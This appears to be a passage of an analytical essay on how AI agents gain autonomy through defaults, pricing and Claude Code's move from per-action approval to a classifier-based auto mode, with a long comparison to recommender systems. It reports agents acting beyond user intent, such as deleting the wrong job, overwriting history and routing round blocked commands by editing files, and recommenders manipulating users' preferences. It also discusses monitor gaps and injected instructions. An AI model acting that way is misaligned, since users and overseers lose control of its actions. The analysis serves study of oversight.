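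Companies have also partly reversed decisions to rely on AI. The Swedish payments company Klarna gave much of its customer service to an AI assistant, then began hiring people again in 2025 so that customers could always reach a human. Its chief executive told Bloomberg that too much focus on cost had lowered quality. Klarna kept the assistant but reduced its role. OpenAI, a seller of AI rather than a buyer, made a similar partial reversal when it stopped automatically sending free users to slower reasoning models.

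Many consumers will accept advice from an AI but not let it buy things. In a survey by the e-commerce company Feedvisor, cited by Marketing Brew, more than 15% of consumers used ChatGPT to research products and 10% had bought something through it. Eric Schmitt, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said it was too soon to tell how widely people would adopt shopping agents. He pointed to distrust of agents with access to credit cards and said many people enjoy shopping. PYMNTS found that 62% of American consumers expected to shop with agents at least occasionally within two years, but people often don't follow through on plans they report in surveys.

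### How sellers spread agents

Agents can also spread because companies make them hard to avoid. Rijo reports that in September 2026, Anthropic began merging Cowork with its ordinary chat app, so that a user can go from a simple question to a long task in the same conversation. People who came for the chatbot now have an agent as well, so the number of people with access to one rises whether or not they wanted it.

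In September, employees of large companies could use OpenAI's dots only if an administrator switched them on, according to Business Today's *OpenAI introduces Dots*. By December, OpenAI had changed the default, so dots were on unless someone switched them off. If 200 of 1,000 administrators would bother to switch dots on and 100 would bother to switch them off, the change raises the number of companies with access from 200 to 900 without changing any administrator's opinion.

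Low prices have a similar effect. OpenAI initially included dots in existing subscriptions at no extra cost, with higher limits for the first month. Muse is free for most users and expensive to run. Zuckerberg wants to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which he said would help it become profitable. Anthropic records the cost of computing for its free users as a sales and marketing expense, in effect treating it as advertising.

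Meta can afford to subsidize Muse because it expects large revenues later. Bell (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* that Zuckerberg predicted Muse would eventually earn more per user than the company's existing apps. Anthropic has a different reason to keep expanding. According to Cabot Wealth, it has committed to spending $895 billion on computing power through 2045, nearly $450 billion of it by the end of 2030. To pay for that, it needs products that use a lot of computing power, such as agents that work for hours.

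Companies can keep using agents because they depend on them, even after the original reason for buying them has gone. ITPro reports that in a poll of 500 US executives by the software company Zapier, 47% said their business would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off service. PitchBook argues that Claude Code is too deeply embedded in customers' systems for them to replace it easily. These customers may therefore renew because switching is difficult rather than because they are satisfied.

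### What sales can reveal about selection

Anthropic's revenue is stronger evidence of demand than Muse's user count, because most of it comes from businesses that pay per use and have returned to buy more. It supports the claim that buyers, especially those with many programmers, find agents worth the price. But that price covers a package of model, tools and permissions, and sales figures don't show how much of the package's value comes from the agent's ability to work unattended.

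Selection can favor autonomy even if users don't want it. If defaults and subsidies give agents a growing share of use, and companies build their next products from the agents that spread, AI systems become more autonomous. Executives and investors then do more of the selecting than users do. This selection is easier to reverse than selection driven by user demand, because a subsidized product can lose its users when the subsidy ends.

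OpenAI will soon have data on demand for autonomy. InfoCity's *OpenAI открыла доступ к ИИ-агентам Dots для подписчиков ChatGPT Plus* (2026) reports that the free period for dots on the Enterprise plan ends on January 13, 2027, and normal billing starts the next day. If use then drops sharply, much of the earlier demand depended on the price. OpenAI could also compare how many companies keep paying among those that let their dots act alone and those that require approval. Cautious companies may differ in other ways, so OpenAI would learn more by randomly assigning approval rules to new customers while keeping the price and model the same.

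## How small, separately approved increases in autonomy add up

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has the fullest public record of changes to its permission rules. At the start of 2026 it asked by default before running any command, but by the autumn it ran most commands without asking. Anthropic announced the main steps and gave reasons for them, so outsiders can follow how separate decisions added up.

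### From approving each action to an automatic check

Claude Code's old default required the user's approval for every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called this "purposefully conservative" but acknowledged that users couldn't start a large task and leave it running unattended. Users could switch off all checks, but Anthropic advised doing so only in isolated environments.

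Auto mode is a middle path in which a second model, the classifier, allows or blocks the agent's actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that reading files and editing them inside the project need no check. A fast filter checks all other actions, and the classifier reasons at length only about those the filter flags. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

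Anthropic designed the classifier largely to catch agents taking unwanted initiative. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

| Date or version | Change |
|---|---|
| Before March 2026 | Claude Code asks before each file change and command |
| March 2026 | Auto mode arrives as an option on the Team plan |
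| August 14, 2026 | Auto mode becomes the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| Late October 2026 | Anthropic starts making it the default in most Claude apps on those plans |
| Version 2.1.283 | Terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan |

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) is the source for the August and October steps, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) is the source for the last step.

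### Anthropic's usage study

Many users had stopped approving each step before auto mode existed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users chose full auto-approval about twice as often as new users and also interrupted more turns. A turn begins when Claude starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

By early January 2026, the longest turn in every thousand had nearly doubled to over 45 minutes, while almost all turn lengths below the 99th percentile stayed stable. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this was because the user base had doubled, which changed the mix of sessions, and because people had returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

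Anthropic concluded that there was a *deployment overhang*, meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. It reached this conclusion partly because the longest turns kept getting longer between model releases. When Anthropic's own staff used Claude, its success rate on the hardest tasks also doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

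The evidence for an overhang is suggestive at best. Claude itself judged whether the tasks succeeded, and turn length is a poor measure of autonomy because a faster model finishes the same work sooner. The study covered only one company's products, which were used mostly for software. The term "overhang" also makes unused autonomy look like waste, which gives a company a reason to loosen permissions further, even though leaving some autonomy unused may protect users from mistakes they haven't noticed.

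On Anthropic's public interface for developers, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Claude partly made up for the reduced supervision by stopping to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

### People compared with the automatic check

Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission requests, and in August 2026 it reported 97%. Most commands are harmless and a careful person would approve them too, so the high rate doesn't prove that users had stopped reading. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they did consider some requests.

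Better evidence comes from a controlled test in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode.

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
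| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain the difference, but the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

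The gap is far too large to be due to chance. The test's design is a bigger concern, because the testers worked in a practice environment and had no code of their own to lose. The test also contained only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff in a separate measurement.

The commands in the test were also clearly dangerous, whereas unwanted initiative often looks like sensible problem-solving. Auto mode missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asked Claude to clean up a set of changes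 had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent had done serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and they may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

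### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Anthropic ran or commissioned both the usage study and the August test, and it sells the product being studied. Independent researchers have found weaknesses in auto mode and in human approval, but none has repeated the August test.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of all actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which auto mode doesn't check. Among the actions it did check, it missed 70% of those that went too far. The paper describes its requests as a different workload from Anthropic's, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. It also tested an early version of auto mode, before Anthropic strengthened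 it.

People can do much better than 13.6% in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software jobs supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond their instructions. Those who approved each action individually blocked 59.6% of these seven actions. Their answers varied with the request. Of 34 people, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce their trip publicly. The requests were few and in plain language, while a programmer may see dozens of technical commands in a session.

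Participants in another group first wrote their own rules about spending, sending, deleting and private data. They chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when the assistant asked. This group blocked only about 40% of the seven actions, so more choice over permissions did not protect people better.

Programmers describe similar habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, 64% of whom often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were about as likely to approve actions this way as the others (61% and 67%). Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to check requests less and didn't use more safeguards to compensate. These results weaken Anthropic's more optimistic interpretation that experienced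 users replace approval with active monitoring, although 57% of the developers reported watching the agent and stepping in when needed.

Companies other than Anthropic have loosened approval too. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) says that OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot, like Claude Code, can approve actions automatically inside a sealed environment. Anthropic says this cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84%. Copilot's command-line version and Cursor also have modes that skip every approval. Codex has its own automatic reviewer, and OpenAI's dots now ask less often for permission the user has already given. The availability of these options doesn't show how many people use them.

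### Drift or repair

This series of changes may have been drift, in which each step made the next look reasonable. Frequent permission requests tired users, who then approved nearly everything or found ways to turn the requests off. In March 2026, Anthropic offered auto mode mainly to people who were already skipping checks, and conceded that for someone who carefully approved every action, the change was "arguably a regression". By June, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands through automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all checks off. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for careful and careless users alike, and justified this by comparing it with a typical user who clicks through requests.

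The series can also be seen as a repair. When people were asked to approve every command, they caught few dangerous ones and did worse the longer they worked. Auto mode adds a check to sessions that would otherwise have started with none. Anthropic measured the failure of manual approval, published the figures and had outside firms attack auto mode before and after improving it. Users can still choose manual approval, and Anthropic still recommends that they personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

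For typical users and obvious dangers, the evidence favors repair. It doesn't settle whether the agent's total autonomy had grown too far, because the August comparison covered only the check and not everything the agent had begun to do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that each instruction set off around ten actions and that people made only about 20% of the decisions about how to do the work. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent operating software, such as deploying it or running data pipelines, rose from 14% to 21%. Mistakes in that work can be harder to undo than mistakes in draft code. The shift came from what users asked for, so nobody had to approve it.

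The case also contains all three parts of selection: permission modes differed in autonomy, users' behavior favored those that interrupted less, and Anthropic changed the default. It is better evidence than sales that some people want an agent to work without interrupting them, since the same model was available in every mode. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115, warns against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may come from fatigue. A user tired of bad requests might have been just as happy with fewer and better ones.

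### The arithmetic of many small changes

Suppose a company makes thirty changes to an agent, each with an independent 1% chance of causing serious harm. The chance that none of them does is 0.99^30, or about 74%, so the chance that at least one does is about 26%. Reviewers who accepted any change with a risk below 2% would have approved all thirty.

Changes can also be harmful only in combination. The parts of the GPT-4o update, for example, had looked beneficial one at a time. Thirty changes form 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs. The changes in most pairs will be unrelated, but if each pair had even a 0.1% chance of interacting harmfully, the chance of at least one harmful pair would be 35%. With the risks of the individual changes included, the total chance of harm would be 52%. Sixty changes would form 1,770 pairs, about four times as many.

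These calculations assume that the risks are independent. If all thirty changes depend on the same classifier, one flaw could make them fail together. If they always fail together, the chance of any harm is 1%, but all thirty harms happen at once. If no two can fail together, the chance of any harm is 30%.

A more serious error occurs when one change makes another riskier. Suppose an agent attempts a damaging action in 100 of every 10,000 tasks. The approval step catches 80% of these, and a user watching the screen catches 80% of the rest.

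| Safeguards in place | Damaging actions that get through |
|---|---|
| Approval and a watching user | 4 |
| Only a watching user | 20 |
| Only approval | 20 |
| Neither | 100 |

If the company tests each change separately, removing approval adds 16 damaging actions, and letting the agent run while the user is away also adds 16. Making both changes adds 96, three times the 32 the company would expect from adding the two results. The company misses this larger effect because each test leaves the other safeguard in place.

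Anthropic has anticipated some interactions of this kind. Auto mode sets aside users' broadest rules for automatic approval, which would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. It also checks tasks that one agent hands to another, because the second agent would otherwise treat the first agent's instructions as the user's. The exemption for edits inside a project is less reassuring. Anthropic allowed it because programmers can review and reverse such edits, but Ji and colleagues found that when an agent lacked the expected command, it often got the same result by editing a file.

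New combinations of features keep appearing. Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026) lists three additions to Claude Code in one week: sessions that can message each other, cloud sessions that run on a customer's own machines, and auto mode as the default. A reviewer considering session messaging and auto mode together would have to ask, for instance, whether a message from another session could count as the user's consent. There is no sign that it did, but reviewing either feature alone would not raise the question.

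### How organizations drift

Accident researchers have studied how competent groups reach a dangerous position through reasonable steps. The sociologist Diane Vaughan examined the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Years before the accident, engineers had found damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, although the design allowed for none. As flights kept returning safely, the engineers came to accept more damage as normal. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance* and stressed that people were mostly following the rules.

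The programmer Simon Willison had predicted a "challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents in 2026. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that an automatic check is better than constant requests for approval, but he wanted more independent confirmation, particularly about attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads. In a test Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its latest models in auto mode. Willison doubted that any check would catch a software package whose instructions tell the agent to install a second, malicious package as a routine step.

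Vaughan's account fits users better than it fits Anthropic. A programmer who approves a hundred commands without harm learns to approve the next one, much as the engineers learned from safe landings. Anthropic, however, noticed that the check was failing and replaced it. The danger for Anthropic is that it will come to accept a person who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands as the standard for judging the next replacement.

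Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described the pressures behind drift in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). Work must not cost too much, demand too much effort or become unsafe. People notice cost and effort every day, so they move away from those two limits and toward the third, which they may not see until an accident. Removing one of several overlapping safeguards usually has no visible effect that would warn them. Both pressures favor asking users for permission less often. Answering requests takes effort, and Anthropic says that business users in auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes).

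Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) explains how American fighter pilots shot down two American helicopters over Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. Different units had gradually replaced the written procedures with habits that suited their own work, which Snook called *practical drift*. This did little harm until the units had to act together, when each assumed that the others were still following the written rules. A company could make the same mistake if its security policy relies on programmers reading each command before approving it. Only 20% of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed logged or audited what their agents did, so many companies would have trouble finding out that their programmers had stopped reading the commands.

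### What a release review compares

Small increases in autonomy can add up if a review only requires each version to be about as safe as the last. Suppose a company rejects any release that raises the rate of unrequested actions by more than 5% over the previous version. Thirty releases that each raise the rate by exactly 5% would all pass, and the rate would end up 4.3 times as high as at the start. If the company also rejected any release with a rate more than 50% above the first version's, it would stop the ninth release.

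An old baseline may include a bad safeguard, as Claude Code's first version arguably did, and it can't be used to assess features that didn't exist yet. A company could therefore also set a fixed limit, such as a maximum number of irreversible, unrequested actions per thousand tasks, and raise it only through an explicit decision.

The result of a safety review depends on whether harm is measured per command or per month, as well as on the baseline. In Anthropic's test, auto mode let through 11% of dangerous commands and people let through 86%, so a dangerous command was about one-eighth as likely to get through under auto mode. But people also use auto mode to give agents more work. If an agent under manual approval attempts ten dangerous commands a month, about nine get through. If it does enough extra work under auto mode to attempt a hundred, eleven get through. Harm per command would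 fall sharply, but harm per month would rise slightly.

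## Recommender systems as a historical precedent

The *recommender systems* that choose what people see on YouTube and Facebook also developed through many separate changes, which the companies tested against metrics. These systems are older and better studied than AI agents, so their history is a useful guide to what can accumulate when a company keeps whatever changes improve its metrics.

### How a recommender works

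A recommender first gathers *candidates*, such as recent posts from a person's friends and groups. Trained models then predict how the person would respond to each post. Finally, the recommender multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results to score the post, and sorts the posts by score. Twitter's system in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of response, including whether a user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

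The weights can matter as much as the predictions. The table uses invented probabilities to compare two posts, first with equal weights and then with the weights Facebook chose in 2018, which gave 1 point to a like and 30 to a substantial comment.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score, equal weights | Score, weights of 1 and 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a friend's baby | 20% | 1% | 0.21 | 0.50 |
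| Political accusation | 5% | 4% | 0.09 | 1.25 |

With the second set of weights, the accusation moves to the top because people argue about it, even though the formula contains nothing about politics or anger.

Companies A/B test new weights and models, and a version that does better on the main metric, such as daily users, becomes the baseline for the next test. Because this process selects versions that bring people back, it can favor a system that holds people's attention for weeks, even if its models are trained only to predict what someone will do in the next few minutes, such as click or comment.

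### YouTube's move to watch time

When Cristos Goodrow took over YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, his team cared most about views. Engineers trained the system to maximize clicks, and views surged, but people often switched quickly between videos without finishing any, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. YouTube later acknowledged that the old system had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, and gave "cleavage thumbnails" as an example. Uploaders had discovered that these thumbnails attracted clicks, presumably without anyone at the company asking for them.

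In March 2012, YouTube changed its suggested videos to favor *watch time*, the time people spend watching. It extended the change to search in October, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Optimizes Search Results By Factoring In Time Watched* (2012). YouTube summed up its test of the new search ranking as "less clicking, more watching". In September, it had also let more of its partners choose their own thumbnails after testing how this affected watch time (YouTube, 2012).

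Uploaders adapted again, some by making shorter videos so that more viewers would reach the end, and others by making longer ones to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that this might not help, because it was measuring how much a video added to the whole viewing session. In 2016 it changed the recommendation system again to focus on "satisfaction", which it judged by surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. Fortune (2019) reported that by 2019 YouTube had two more metrics, total time on the site and "quality watch time".

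YouTube noticed an unwanted effect of its metric and corrected it, which suggests that a company can counter such effects. But the correction also served its business. YouTube told uploaders that longer viewing would create more opportunities for revenue, so the case doesn't show what a company does when a correction is expensive.

### Facebook's points for meaningful interactions

Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less during 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually leave. In January 2018, Mosseri (2018), then head of the News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with friends and rank those higher. The company called its new metric *meaningful social interactions*, or MSI.

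Internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 show how Facebook chose the weights. According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, staff had just over a month to choose them. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries and studied how extra likes or comments affected how much people posted. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a substantial comment, message or reshare earned 30. Interactions between people who weren't close counted for less, with the total multiplied by 0.3 for strangers. Before the launch, Facebook tested different strengths of the formula on some users.

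The change mostly worked by Facebook's own measures. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that, in tests in August 2018, the change had slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. It also reports that people spent less time on Facebook, whereas Metz cites a later internal note in which time spent on the News Feed rose. The two documents may have covered different periods or measured time differently.

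Publishers and political parties changed what they posted in response to Facebook's new ranking. The chief executive of BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". A Polish party estimated that the ranking had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80%. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that they tried not to attack opponents harshly, but that "you use what works".

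The people who gave these accounts had a reason to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, and political divisions had been growing long before the change. But parties in several countries described the same incentive, and Facebook's own data supported them. An internal analysis in November 2018 found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the posts attracted more negative comments, and that the same was true for other large publishers.

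Facebook's feed selected among varied posts by showing some to more people, and users then wrote more posts like the successful ones. The feed favored posts that drew comments, and this spread anger because angry posts tended to draw them. It also favored anger directly, since an angry emoji counted five times as much as a like. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* uses Facebook's history to illustrate how little control engineers have over the outcome of such feedback loops.

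The later history depended more on deliberate choices. In spring 2020, Facebook stopped giving civic and health posts a boost based on the further comments and shares they were likely to generate as people passed them on. Removing the boost had reduced the spread of false content in tests. When staff proposed extending the change, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but according to an internal memo, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Nobody had specified the original side effect, but from then on Zuckerberg knew about it and put the MSI metric first. Later that year, Facebook cut the value of the angry emoji to zero. Staff had also considered half a point, and asked the communications team which value would be easier to defend in public.

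### Recommenders that change their users

Facebook's ranking changed what people wrote. A recommender might also change what its users like. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a system can predict clicks more accurately either by improving its predictions or by making people easier to predict. They call a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs *auto-induced distributional shift*. For example, if inflammatory articles drive moderate readers away from a news site, the remaining readers may be more predictable.

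Whether a recommender learns to use this second route depends partly on the time horizon used in its training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user clicks on 40% of posts from their own political side and 10% of posts from the other side. Each opposing post they see annoys them and raises their click rate on own-side posts by 10 percentage points, up to 70%. Own-side posts don't change the user's taste. The recommender will show ten posts.

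| Opposing posts shown first | Expected clicks on them | Expected clicks on the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 × 0.4 = 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 8 × 0.6 = 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 7 × 0.7 = 4.9 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 6 × 0.7 = 4.2 | 4.6 |

A short-sighted recommender, trained only on the next click, always shows the post with a 40% chance of being clicked. Over ten posts it averages four clicks, and the user's tastes stay the same. A far-sighted recommender, trained on total clicks, starts with three opposing posts. It averages 5.2 clicks, and the user becomes more partisan. With four posts or fewer to show, changing the user would not increase total clicks.

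*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a larger simulation of this kind, with 30 recommendations and five types of user. By the paper's definition, a system exploits *user tampering* if its training leads it to make a recommendation that the same training would not have led to if recommendations didn't affect preferences. The far-sighted system in the simulation first identified which side a user was on, then showed mostly opposing content, and in the second half showed content the user now liked more. It didn't do this to the centrist user, whose tastes it couldn't usefully change.

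Kasirzadeh and Evans had built the polarizing effect of opposing posts into the simulation, so the result doesn't show that real people react this way. The system consistently learned to tamper, although tampering gained it little. A crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first third of the time and then stuck with the most-clicked source, earned similar rewards.

Short-sighted systems can also change tastes, if the posts that earn the most clicks today happen to affect what people want tomorrow. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) reports a simulation in which short-sighted and far-sighted recommenders both moved users toward tastes that were easier to satisfy. The far-sighted one moved them further and scored 7.49 for engagement, compared with 5.71 for the short-sighted one. Judged by users'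 original tastes, the same recommendations scored −0.08 for the far-sighted system and 1.99 for the short-sighted one. A change in tastes is therefore not enough to show planning. Better evidence would be a system that gives up clicks now to get more later, as in the table.

Carroll and colleagues largely prevented the shift by penalizing it during the far-sighted system's training, but engagement then fell to 5.28. A company that chose between versions by engagement alone would reject the safer one. The researchers designed the simulation to reward manipulation, and noted that nobody had measured how often manipulation occurs in practice.

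### Far-sighted behavior from short-sighted parts

Krueger and colleagues studied selection in a simple game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains it half a point in the current round but loses it a point in the next. Learners trained only on the immediate reward defected, as intended. The researchers then trained many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. In large populations, cooperation often took over, although training still rewarded each learner only for the current round. Learners that happened to cooperate scored better because they benefited from their own earlier cooperation, so the procedure copied them.

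In a toy news recommender, the same copying procedure improved accuracy sooner and caused larger shifts in users' interests. This extra shift appeared only in systems already more than 60% accurate.

An A/B test that compares versions by how many people return after several weeks could have a similar effect. Each version keeps its own group of users, so it benefits from any change it causes in them. Krueger and colleagues tried to remove this advantage by rotating learners between environments, so each inherited the effects of another's choices. This worked in the game but not in the toy recommender. It remains unknown whether A/B tests on real platforms have favored systems that change their users.

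### What audits and experiments found

Milli and colleagues measured how engagement ranking changes the content of a feed. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users and the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then rated both sets in random order, without being told which was which. The table gives the differences between the two sets, measured in standard deviations. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

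| Outcome | Algorithm compared with chronological order |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the other side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Users barely preferred the algorithm's choices overall and liked its political choices less. Yet in Twitter's own A/B tests, the algorithm had made people spend more time on the site. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin report in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* that an internal Facebook presentation from 2018 likewise claimed that usage dropped immediately wherever the company turned ranking off. A ranked feed makes more of the choices itself than a chronological feed, which mostly follows the user's own choice of accounts. The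 version that decided more for the user did better on the metrics. This is the closest this history comes to selection for autonomy, though a ranked feed is still only a tool system.

Asking users what they want might not solve the problem. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the same tweets by users' stated preferences, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward that side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with more candidate tweets might do better.

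A more hostile feed doesn't necessarily make people more hostile for long. In a study led by Andrew Guess during the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta turned off the ranking algorithm for some Facebook and Instagram users. Milli and colleagues report that the study found no significant effect on hostility between political camps over periods of two weeks to three months. Bocconi University's *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?* reports that the Facebook experiment had no measurable effect on political attitudes. Users in both groups read posts from the same authors, so the experiment couldn't detect changes that ranking had caused in what everyone posts, such as those the Polish party described.

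A newer experiment suggests another reason for the null result. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) switched some users of X, formerly Twitter, from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one, and others the opposite way. The study included 4,965 Americans, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* reports that switching to the algorithmic feed made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important. Switching to the chronological feed had little effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off can therefore miss effects it has already had.

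The effect didn't detectably extend to people's party loyalties. It also isn't clear that a metric was responsible. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts, but this could have resulted from engagement, company decisions, or both. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* shows one way to investigate this, by comparing the videos that automated accounts saw with those that engagement alone would have predicted.

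The main worry about YouTube was that its recommendations led viewers step by step to extreme videos. Later studies, which Milli and colleagues summarize, found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. To isolate the recommender's influence, researchers need to know what the same viewer would have watched with different recommendations. *Systematic review* notes that most early audits couldn't show this because they followed recommendations from a starting video and ignored the viewer's history.

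*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports experiments in which participants chose up to five videos in a session. After each video, some saw three suggestions from the same political perspective and one from the other, while others saw two of each. The slanted suggestions did little to polarize people, though one session can't rule out an effect that builds up over years.

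### How far the precedent applies to AI agents

Recommender systems provide good evidence that repeatedly improving a system on a metric can have large effects that nobody specified. The evidence is stronger for effects on what people post and see than for effects on what they believe. The conditions that produced these effects also exist for AI agents. Companies judge assistants partly by engagement and agents partly by benchmark scores, use A/B tests to choose between versions, and worry about losing users to competitors.

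The precedent provides little evidence about planning. Carroll and colleagues describe recommenders as traditionally short-sighted, although platforms have increasingly used reinforcement learning to raise long-term engagement. The YouTube and Facebook cases can be explained without a system that planned to change anyone. Developers train AI agents to complete multi-step tasks, so agents are more like the far-sighted recommender in the worked example. But their training mostly rewards finished work. An agent would have a similar incentive to change its user only if its reward depended on that user's later reactions, for instance if it were rewarded for the user's approval over a whole project and the user could become easier to please.

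A feed can also only rank posts that already exist. Facebook's ranking could spread angry posts only because people wrote them. An agent can produce new behavior by itself, such as an unusual way around a blocked website, so unwanted variants can appear without outsiders inventing them.

Agents are easier to correct than feeds in one respect, because users tell them what they want. A feed has to infer this from what people click, and Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, call such behavior at best an indirect proxy for the values people state. An agent's user can compare the result with the request, though this helps less when the agent does something extra that leaves no visible trace.

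Recommender systems and AI agents also differ in who pays for them. Advertisers supplied nearly all of Facebook's $86 billion revenue in 2020, so a person who disliked the feed but kept scrolling was still valuable to the company. A business that pays for a coding agent can cancel when the work is bad. This protection is weaker for consumer agents such as Muse, which most people use for free.

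## Whether selected agency is safer or riskier than designed agency

A fair comparison needs two agents that are equally good at their tasks, one with designed agency and one with selected agency, and no such pair seems to exist.

Developers also train designed agents by reinforcement learning, because an engineer can decide that an agent should work for a week but can't write that ability directly into a network's weights. The difference between designed and selected agency is whether somebody specified and reviewed the agent's overall agency, and a company may do only part of this. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI chose the long working time but didn't learn how the model responded to obstacles until staff began using it.

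### Small steps and feedback from use

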